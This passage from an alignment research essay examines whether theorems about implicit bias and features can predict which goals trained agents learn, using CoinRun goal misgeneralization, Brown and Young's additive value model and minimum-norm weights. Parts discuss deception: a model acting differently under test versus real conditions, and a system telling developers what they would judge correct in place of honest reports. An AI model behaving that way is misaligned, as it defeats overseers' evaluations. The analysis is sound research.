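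### Taking internal features as inputs

The argument might still work if we measure distance between activations inside the network instead of between inputs. The last few layers form a small network whose input is a list of activations φ(x), so we could apply the theorems to that network. If φ(x) had one entry for "coin nearby" and another for "end of level nearby", moving the coin away from the end of the level would produce a clearly unfamiliar list.

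There is evidence that networks represent concepts almost linearly. If they do, theorems about simple models might describe their last layers reasonably well. The forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* notes that researchers can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a linear subspace of its activations, and that they can add together the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs.

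The earlier layers determine where a new situation lands in the space of activations, and theorems about the last layers don't constrain this. Layer normalization also keeps the activations bounded, so they can't move far along a ray.

The relevant feature may also be missing. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent and let it ask an expert agent for help in unfamiliar situations. When it asked based on its uncertainty about its next action, it mostly asked at the far right wall and rarely at the coin. An anomaly detector run on the screen images did barely better, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. A detector run on the activations of the agent's next-to-last layer did better still, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

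Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper that saw the images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw only the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the activations don't represent the coin at all. If so, φ(x) hardly changes when the coin moves, so the last layers receive a familiar input and produce a familiar answer. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges is a good strategy anyway, and the helper might have ignored information about the coin in the activations.

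### A change of meaning as a new combination

The guarantees for unseen combinations are a more natural fit because they don't depend on distance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that an input can be out of distribution because previously correlated features no longer occur together, as when the coin is not at the end of the level. But the additive theorem gives no guarantee in that case. Training pairs "coin" only with "end of level" and "no coin" only with everywhere else, so the graph of combinations is in two disconnected pieces.

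More varied training data can connect the graph without making the prediction right. Suppose an assistant has learned a value of 1 for reading files in a test folder, reading a live database and deleting files in the test folder. An additive rule then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for deleting the live database. Whether a context makes an action unacceptable often depends on the action, and an additive rule cannot represent that dependence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also mentions inputs with an important feature that never occurred in training, and an additive model has no learned value for such a feature.

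Brown and Young come closest to a predictive theory of goals along these lines. In their model, an object's value is a sum over its features, and training on a goal object raises that object's value until it reaches a fixed level 1/τ. If all values start at 0 and φ lists the goal's features, another object φ′ ends up with the value

(1/τ)·K(φ′, φ)/K(φ, φ), where K(φ′, φ) = φ′·SSᵀφ.

The matrix S describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it confuses with each other. The formula is kernel regression on a single example, as in the small network that learned the output 2 at x = 1, but here the input is an object's features.

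Suppose shape has weight 4 in SSᵀ, colour has weight 1, there is no confusion between features, and 1/τ = 5. After training on a red cross, the cross shape has a value of 4 and red has a value of 1. Given a black cross and a red diamond, the agent picks the cross in 95% of the mazes in which it reaches either object. If the agent then trains on a red plus, which already has a value of 1 from its colour, training raises that value to 5. The increase of 4 is divided 4 to 1 between shape and colour, so the plus shape gains 3.2 and red gains 0.8. The red cross now has a value of 5.8 and the red plus 5, so the agent still prefers its first goal to the one it was trained on last.

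The real agents showed both effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared between the two goals held back the value of the new one. With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, the model predicted choices between 276 pairs of objects better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one with interactions between features. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains relatively little of the variation.

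The main limitation here is that Brown and Young fitted S to the agents' choices instead of deriving it from the network or its training. All the experiments used one type of network in one maze game, where every object combines a shape and a colour, so an additive model had a good chance of working.

### Small weights as a preference among goals

The minimum-norm results seem to offer what the goal experiments lack, a ranking of solutions that fit the training data equally well. But this ranking depends on the sizes of the features, which the theorem doesn't determine. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of a "coin" feature of size 1 and an "end of level" feature of size 3, which always occur together in training with a target output of 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.1 and 0.3. The coin then contributes 0.1 to the output and the end of the level contributes 0.9, so an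 agent that has to choose between them goes to the end. If both features had size 1, each would contribute half. In general, each feature's contribution is proportional to its squared size.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about goals from such preferences for simplicity. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites a result from Bayesian learning theory that a simpler, less accurate model can be preferred to a more accurate, complex one. It argues that for something as complex as human values, this bias could favour simplistic and dangerous alternatives. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that a preference for simplicity makes deception less likely, because networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a deceptive system would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

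The reassuring argument depends on how we measure the size of a change in the input. A language model has to respond very differently to "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe", which differ by one word. If the activations for "this is a test" and "this is real" are far apart, even a function that varies slowly over the activations can separate them. Until someone measures these distances, the preference for slowly varying functions isn't evidence for or against the reassuring argument.

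The same essay gives a stronger argument against the idea that training picks at random among the networks that fit. It cites an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but fail on test data. The networks they found scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and they lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Ordinary training clearly favors some of the networks that fit over others. But a conventional test set usually resembles the training data, and in CoinRun both goals succeed on every level that resembles the training levels, so this experiment doesn't show which goal training favors.

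Friedl and colleagues consider a weather system that may be asked whether the sun was shining, which neither it nor its developers observe directly. An honest system reports its own best guess, while another reports whatever the developers would judge to be correct. If the developers' judgements are always right in training, both systems get perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. Their argument considers strategies that are indifferent between all systems that act optimally under every change of distribution. A theorem about implicit bias could in principle show which system training favours, but the existing ones rank functions by frequency, degree or norm, and nothing connects these rankings to the difference between honesty and guessing what the evaluator believes.

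### What a theorem about goals would have to predict

A theorem about goals would first have to predict, from the architecture and the training data, which features form and how strongly. In Brown and Young's setting, this would mean calculating S before training any agents. In CoinRun, it would mean predicting whether the agent's last layers represent the coin.

It would also have to predict how misgeneralization falls as distinguishing examples become more common. For a linear model, we can calculate this. Suppose the coin and end-of-level features both have size 1 and occur together in a fraction 1 − p of training examples, with target 1. In the rest, half the examples contain only the coin, with target 1, and half only the end, with target 0. Under gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from zero weights, the weight on the end of the level soon approaches

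½·e^(−pt/2),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. At p = 2%, this weight takes about 69 units of time to halve, and at p = 20% about 7. The model therefore predicts that ten times as much training makes up for distinguishing examples being ten times rarer, and that any share above zero is enough eventually. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell as they moved the coin in more training levels, so researchers could test a prediction of this form on real agents by varying the length of training as well.

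To apply to a fine-tuned model, a theorem would have to quantify how much of the model's behaviour in a new context comes from pretraining. It could then predict, for instance, how many examples of bad medical advice would change the model's answers about history, and whether a model with different pretraining would need more.

Finally, a prediction about a goal has to cover more than one action. If a theorem implies that the CoinRun agent pursues the end of the level, it should also imply what the agent does when a wall blocks the usual route and the only detour starts to the left. An agent that pursues the end would take the detour, while an agent that has only learned to go right would stay at the wall.
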